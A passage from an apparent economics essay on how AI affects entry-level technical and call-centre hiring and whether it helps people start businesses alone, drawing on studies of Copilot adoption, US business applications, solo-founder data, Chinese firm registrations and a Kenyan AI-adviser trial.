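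The review dates were therefore close to random. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Most firms would have made the same decision whatever their review date, so the effect on the others must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these firms cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

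The fall was concentrated in junior jobs made up mostly of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, but the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Firms didn't lay more people off or shift hiring to India. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff didn't change, so a general budget squeeze at review time is an unlikely explanation.

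This is probably the best evidence so far that AI has reduced entry-level hiring. It covers large employers, and some of the juniors they turned away may have found work at smaller ones. It also covers an early product, since the data end in June 2025, before coding agents were common in large companies. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

The study also helps explain why other studies reach different results. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to causes other than AI, so a study that compares occupations can overstate how much AI has reduced hiring. Early adopters had also been hiring more than other firms before Copilot existed, so a study that compares adopters with non-adopters can make AI's effect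 on jobs look better than it is. This may have happened in Ramp's second study.

### Call centres

Answering routine customer questions is one of the jobs where AI's cost advantage looks largest. In Tannenbaum's trial, a chat cost 6 cents with an AI agent and $3.40 with a person. Employment has fallen far less than one might expect from that difference.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call center headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries, where each conversation that AI handles saves the most in wages.

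In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. This makes a general slowdown a less likely cause, but doesn't rule out others, such as customers switching to apps and websites. Of the call-centre workers who move to other jobs, only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where pay is typically 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

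The Philippines seems to be an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also describes rapid growth in overseas call centres. The Philippine figure includes computing and back-office work, so call centres could be shrinking while the industry as a whole grows. Companies may also be moving calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones, so call-centre employment could rise in the Philippines while falling worldwide.

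The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. Between 30% and 45% of American call-centre staff leave each year. At the lower rate, employers could have made the whole reduction in two years by leaving about one vacancy in 16 unfilled. The occupation could therefore shrink without anyone losing a job to AI, and most of the people affected would be applicants who were not hired.

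### Total employment

Across all ages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. They cite studies by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, said AI had had little effect on employment so far. They expected it to raise productivity by 2.25% and reduce headcount by 1.2% over the next three years. Those forecasts imply that output will rise by only about 1%. That corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.5 in the formula, so these executives don't seem to expect lower costs to bring in many new customers.

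An S&P Global survey found that AI's net effect on employment worldwide was −5 points over the past year, after an earlier report had found a neutral or slightly positive effect. The score appears to summarise firms' answers, so it doesn't mean that AI removed 5% of jobs.

A larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) calculate that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path. The number of white-collar jobs has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

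The figure of 1.5 million assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate, which it may not have. The two groups mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. As in the payroll data, the shortfall consists of people firms never hired.

Total employment is a poor measure of any effect AI has on beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI in November 2022. Even if AI had caused the entire 19% shortfall in those jobs, it would have reduced total employment in the sample by only about 1%.

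## Who can now start a business?

A graduate who can't find an entry-level job could use the same cheap AI to start her own business. A new business used to need a developer, a copywriter or a salesperson before it could earn much, and hiring them took savings or investors. AI now does some of their work for far less, so people with little money should be able to start businesses they couldn't have started before.

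### Staff, capital and co-founders

Most businesses have no employees. Fortune (2026) cites a Census Bureau count of 29.8 million such companies in the United States, with combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion. That is an average of $57,000 each, before expenses. AI makes little difference to whether a plumber or a piano teacher can start a business alone, since they always could.

The first step fits software and online businesses better. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) studied American startups listed on Crunchbase, which investors use as a database of young companies. These startups had an average of 4.6 employees at the end of the year they were founded.

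Few people could pay a software developer $196,000 a year from savings, so the second step is also right about this kind of business. But founders have long been able to get the skill by giving a partner a share of the company instead of a salary. AI may therefore replace co-founders as much as employees. A founder who would have split her company equally with a programmer now keeps all of it, though she does without his judgement and contacts.

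Startups seem to be getting by with fewer people. Bena and colleagues compared startups in fields where people use AI for many tasks with those in other fields, before and after 2022. They estimate that AI cut staff in the more exposed startups by nearly 25%, or about one person in an average firm. Bowen's analysis for the payroll company Gusto, *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (2026), found a smaller drop. In industries where AI is useful, firms that started in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after a year than firms that started in 2023. Gusto's payroll data leave out founders who hire nobody, so the true drop may be larger. But interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, and some startups may have hired fewer people because money was harder to raise, rather than because of AI.

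### Applications and employers

If the fourth step is right, people should be starting more businesses, and in the United States they are. The Census Bureau counts applications for an employer identification number, a tax number that a business needs before it can pay staff. Owners who don't plan to hire often apply too, for example to open a business bank account.

*US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 501,609 applications in October 2026. Only 34,131 of these applicants, or 6.8%, planned to pay wages, according to *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026). The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of the applications, or 5.6%, to lead to a business with employees within four quarters. The share remains low over a longer period. *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (Census Bureau,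 2026) projects that 5.6% of June's applications will lead to an employer within four quarters and 7.7% within eight.

Those projections come from a model that estimates how likely each application is to lead to a business with a payroll. The bureau has actual four-quarter counts only for applications up to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out, so nobody yet knows how many later applicants hired anyone. If AI lets the same sort of applicant manage without staff, the model will predict too many employers until newer records correct it. The bureau adds those records each December.

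Monthly averages show when the growth happened. The figures below come from FRED's *Business Applications* and from Duprey's averages:

| Period | Applications per month | Compared with 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 292,000 | – |
| 2021 | 451,000 | +54% |
| 2022 | 424,000 | +45% |
| 2023 | 457,000 | +56% |
| 2024 | 434,000 | +48% |
| 2025 | 468,000 | +60% |
| 2026, to October | 528,000 | +81% |

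The rise in business applications began during the pandemic, and more than half of it had happened by 2022, before most people had heard of generative AI. For two years after ChatGPT's release, applications stayed close to their 2021 level. They jumped again in 2025 and 2026, when agents were becoming useful, to 22% above their 2024 level. If AI has had a large effect on the total, it is probably in this second jump.

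Duprey considers AI the most likely reason for the boom, but the same article offers another. An index of consumer confidence fell from 53.6 to 48.0 in the year to October, while unemployment was only 4.1%. People who have jobs but worry about losing them have a good reason to start a business on the side.

America has more new business owners but, judging by applications to start businesses, fewer who plan to hire. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, finds that applications with planned wages have declined overall since October 2022, as have applications from corporations.

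### Whom the solo-founder figures cover

Three widely quoted sources report a boom in people starting companies alone, and each counts a different group.

| Source | Who is in the data | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's research institute | Applicants for a tax number | One-person applications up more than 20% since early 2025 |
| Stripe Atlas | Companies that use Stripe's incorporation service | 63% of new C corporations had a single founder in the second quarter of 2026 |
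| Carta | Startups that use Carta to record who owns their shares | 36% of those founded in 2025 had a single founder |

The Nasdaq figure, from Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), covers the widest range of businesses. But it starts in January 2025, when total applications were 11% below their 2024 average, so part of any rise since then is a recovery.

Stripe's 63% comes from *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026). The figure covers C corporations, the legal form venture capital investors usually want, so it is weak evidence about shops or consultants. Stripe incorporated 23,000 companies through Atlas in 2025. That was one in five of the C corporations formed in Delaware, the usual state for startups, but equal to only 0.4% of all business applications that year.

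The share in Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) is lower because it covers companies at a later stage. Solo Founders (2026), a newsletter that promotes founding alone, explains that Stripe counts companies when they incorporate and Carta counts them when they start raising money. Some founders find a partner between those two points, and some never try to raise money.

Solo founding was also growing before AI could do much of the work. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) puts the share of startups with a solo founder at 23.7% in 2019. The share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year to reach 31% in 2024, then rose by five points in 2025. As with business applications, the growth seems to have sped up recently.

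### Is AI the cause?

Gallacher compared growth in business applications across 19 sectors between October 2022 and March 2026, using an index of how much of each sector's work AI is suited to. Applications rose by 46% in professional services, which scores high on the index, and by 7% in construction, which doesn't. On average, each extra point on the index was associated with 15 percentage points more growth. The relationship was loose: applications rose by only 7% in finance and insurance, which had the highest score, but by 14% in restaurants and hotels, which scored near the bottom.

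The main problem with this evidence is that remote work could also explain it. The sectors most exposed to AI are largely those in which people can work from home, and across the 19 sectors the two measures have a correlation of 0.91. When Gallacher used 82 narrower industries and included both measures, remote work still predicted growth and AI exposure no longer did. He argues that remote work isn't really a rival explanation, because the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of being exposed to AI. But a lasting shift to remote work would produce the same pattern even without AI. The timing supports his case better, because the link between AI exposure and applications faded in early 2024, then came back and kept growing from that spring, four years after remote work took off.

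Bena and colleagues measured exposure by what people actually asked Claude to do. Using a business directory, they found that the number of new firms rose by 20% more in exposed industries than in others after 2022. The gap was only 3.8% in data on business applications, but those data combine exposed and unexposed industries into broad sectors, which would shrink the difference. Still, 20% is at the top of the range of results and is not typical.

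They also found that AI-exposed industries gained jobs in new firms, because there were more of those firms even though each was smaller. Employment at firms less than about two years old rose by 7.4% relative to other industries. This doesn't fit with the study's other headline figures, since 20% more firms with 25% fewer staff each would mean 10% fewer jobs:

> 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90

The likely explanation is that the 25% comes from Crunchbase, which covers mostly technology startups. A 20% increase in firms with a 7.4% increase in jobs implies that the average new firm is about 10% smaller, which is closer to Bowen's 6% than to the 25%.

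The study with the strongest design, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), mapped more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024 onto a grid of cells of about five square kilometres. It compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city, so a citywide tax break or slump can't explain differences between them. Before ChatGPT, the number of new firms followed the same trend in both kinds of cell. Afterwards, the cells with AI patents each gained about five more new firms per quarter, or 51,000 across the country, equal to 6% of all new firms. There was no comparable increase in areas with many patents in other fields.

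All of the increase came from small firms, and the number of new large firms fell. The new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were starting a company for the first time. That is what the four-step argument predicts. But OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so its release could have had an effect there only through publicity, workarounds and the Chinese models that followed. Some of the new firms may also have opened in a neighbourhood with AI expertise instead of one nearby, in which case the national total rose by less than 6%.

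Payment records give a rough upper limit on how much of the increase in US business applications AI could explain. JPMorganChase found that 10% of small businesses that started in 2025 were paying for AI within six months, a share that businesses started in 2019 took more than six years to reach. If 10% of applicants in 2026 also paid for AI, and none of them would have applied without it, they would account for 53,000 applications a month, a little over half of the increase since 2024. Most of them would surely have applied anyway. But these records may miss the many founders who use free AI or a personal subscription, and the share who pay has probably grown since. AI could explain a good part of the recent increase, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

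### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people who already run a business. The researchers randomly chose some of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya to receive an AI business assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and followed the revenue and profit of all 640.

On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Businesses that had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15% from using it, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is easy to miss among 640 small businesses whose takings vary a lot. The trial therefore doesn't show that the average effect was zero, though the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence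 on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the trial couldn't rule zero out.

Otis and colleagues report that stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice. The groups differed because of which advice they chose and how they carried it out. An AI model will suggest ten ways to increase sales, and some of them will be wrong for a particular shop. An owner who doesn't know her customers well enough to pick out the good suggestions may cut her prices, attract no new customers and lose money on the old ones.

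The trial used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and a current model might give fewer bad suggestions. The assistant gave advice but didn't build websites or write to customers, so the trial didn't test the kind of work founders used to hire people for. All the participants already had a business, so the trial also didn't test whether AI helps people start one.

There is less evidence on how AI affects young companies' hiring and fundraising, and none of it comes from trials. Bena and colleagues cite a study of existing high-growth startups in which the firms most exposed to AI expanded and raised money faster, even as their workforce shrank by 3%. If AI mainly reduced the need for capital, one might expect these firms to raise less. Founders may instead be using the savings to grow faster, or investors may be keen on anything connected with AI.

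### Two founders without staff

Fortune describes a founder called Snyder, who had no technical background and spent six months building an online platform with Replit's AI coding tools. The platform serves nonprofits that can't afford a human consultant, which is roughly 93% of nonprofits in the United States. Snyder now manages most of her clients through it and is still its only full-time employee.

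Snyder couldn't program, but she seems to have had a service to sell and known who needed it. She also had time. If she worked on the platform full time for six months, then at $30 an hour her unpaid work was worth about $31,000, probably far more than the tools cost. Someone with no savings and no other income couldn't have worked unpaid for that long, however cheap the AI was.

Carey's article quotes Pauline Clavelloux, who built a software business with €10,000 a month in recurring revenue without paying for advertising. She says she did it by talking to users every day and adding only features several customers had asked for. Clavelloux has founded four companies on her own. Another founder in the article, Marc Lou, has founded 34.

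AI made it cheaper for founders like these to build a product, and they spent their own time finding out what people would pay for. Stripe and Fortune chose them because they succeeded. For each founder like Clavelloux, there may be hundreds of others who have the same tools but no customers and get no coverage.

### What AI doesn't make cheaper

**Customers.** Carey studied solo founders whose companies incorporated in 2022 and 2023, comparing the top tenth by revenue with those in the middle. Both groups had built and sold a product, but nearly 30% of the top group's customers came back the following month, compared with 8% of the middle group's. AI can help a founder reach more people, though each message is worth less when inboxes are crowded. It can't make those people want to buy again.

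**Trust and liability.** A new firm has no reviews or past clients to vouch for it. AI can write a convincing website for any firm, honest or not, so customers can now learn less about a firm from a good website. A founder is also generally responsible for what she sells. If an AI makes a mistake in a client's tax return, the client will want compensation from her, not from the company that made the model. She can buy insurance, but insurers have to charge for the risk of such mistakes, which AI doesn't remove.

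**Stock, premises and licences.** How much AI lowers the cost of starting depends on how much of that cost was writing, design and code. These figures are invented:

| | Café | Online bookkeeping service |
|---|---|---|
| Premises, equipment and stock | $80,000 | $1,000 |
| Licences, insurance and professional fees | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Website, marketing material and software | $5,000 | $5,000 |
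| **Total** | **$90,000** | **$8,000** |
| **Total if AI halves the third row** | **$87,500** | **$5,500** |
| Saving | 3% | 31% |

The data fit this fairly well. In China, Cai and colleagues found that most of the extra firms were in retail, business services and online platforms, while the number of new construction and manufacturing firms fell slightly. In the United States, business applications fell by 7% in manufacturing and 18% in wholesale trade between October 2022 and March 2026.

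The Kenyan trial suggests that a founder needs to know her business well enough to reject bad advice. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, warns that founders who rely on AI uncritically can lose abilities they already had. It also argues that how founders use AI will matter more than whether they use it.

AI also brings a new weakness, dependence on the companies that supply it. Bena and colleagues looked at startups whose products depend on AI and found that only 5% could largely do without other companies' models, while 44% depended on them heavily. A founder who relies on another company's model instead of hiring people is vulnerable if that supplier raises prices, withdraws the model or starts selling a similar product.

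### More founders, more rivals

When it becomes cheaper to start a business, it becomes cheaper for everyone. Suppose a founder can afford to spend $10,000 on trying out ideas, counting the value of her own time. At $2,450 per attempt, the cost of a month with a freelancer in the earlier example, she can test four. At $1,195, the cost with AI, she can test eight. If each idea has a 10% chance of working, her chance of at least one success rises from 34% to 57%:

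> 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%
>
> 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

Now suppose other people make the same calculation and twice as many enter the market. If the number of customers stays the same and each idea's chance of working halves to 5%, the chance that at least one of her eight ideas works is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, about the same as when she tried half as many. Her customers have more firms to choose from and probably pay less, so the benefit of cheap entry goes mostly to them.

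Few markets will be that bad. A new product can bring in people who weren't buying anything before, as Snyder's platform may have done for small nonprofits. A founder also does better if she knows something her rivals don't. Such a bad outcome is most likely where anyone with the same subscription could make the same product in a weekend.

Judging by Stripe's figures, the market seems to be getting more crowded. Among solo founders who incorporated through Atlas, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while the revenue needed to reach the top tenth was 19% higher. A founder at that threshold made 61 times as much as the median founder in 2025, up from 34 times four years ago. The two yearly changes imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase came between 2024 and 2025.

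The median can fall without any particular founder doing worse. When starting a company gets easier, more people try it with a weak idea or only a few hours a week to spare, and they pull the median down. The figures also seem to conflict with those of Stripe's chief executive, Collison (2025), who wrote in *Atlas Year* that the median Atlas startup of 2025 earned 39% more in its first six months than the median startup of 2024. Both sets of figures could be right if companies with several founders did far better than before, or if the two calculations covered different sets of companies. Neither set is evidence that the typical solo founder has become richer.

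Having a partner still seems to help. Solo founders in Carey's data earned more than teams early on. After two years, though, the top tenth of teams had 53% more revenue than the top tenth of solo founders, after allowing for investment. Among the most successful 1% of companies that had taken no outside money, the gap was only 5%. People who choose to start alone may differ from those who find a partner, so the gap doesn't measure what a partner adds, but it suggests that most founders shouldn't treat an AI subscription as a full substitute for a partner.

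### Does cheap AI spread opportunity or reward the strong?

The best evidence that AI spreads opportunity comes from where new firms appear and who starts them. Bena and colleagues found that the extra startups in industries exposed to AI were spread over more counties than before. The increase was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, where venture capital is concentrated, and in places with few workers who specialised in the founder's industry. In China, the increase came from small firms and included more first-time founders. Both results would be surprising if AI helped only people who already had money and connections.

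The same studies show that skill matters a lot. In Bena and colleagues' data, founders in exposed industries increasingly came from jobs where people use AI heavily, and the number who said they had AI skills roughly doubled. They were less likely than before to mention raising money or making deals. Cai and colleagues found the surge only in places that already had AI expertise. In Kenya, the same assistant widened the gap between good and struggling businesses.

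Established firms have an advantage too. In a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, the 18% of firms that were using AI employed 32% of the workers, because large firms were more likely to use it (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). JPMorganChase found that small businesses with employees were nearly twice as likely to pay for AI as those without. Smith (2026) concludes from a national survey of owners with fewer than ten employees that the smallest businesses may have the most to gain from AI and the most trouble making it work (*The Main Street AI Paradox*).

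The first set of findings is mostly about who can start a business and the second is mostly about who does well, so they conflict less than they seem to. AI has probably made money less important for starting an online or professional business, and made skill and knowledge of customers more important for surviving in one. This helps a bookkeeper who knows what her clients need but could never afford a developer. It helps a graduate with no job, savings or trade much less. She can now build a product for the price of a subscription, but graduates used to learn what customers want in entry-level jobs, and she can't get one.
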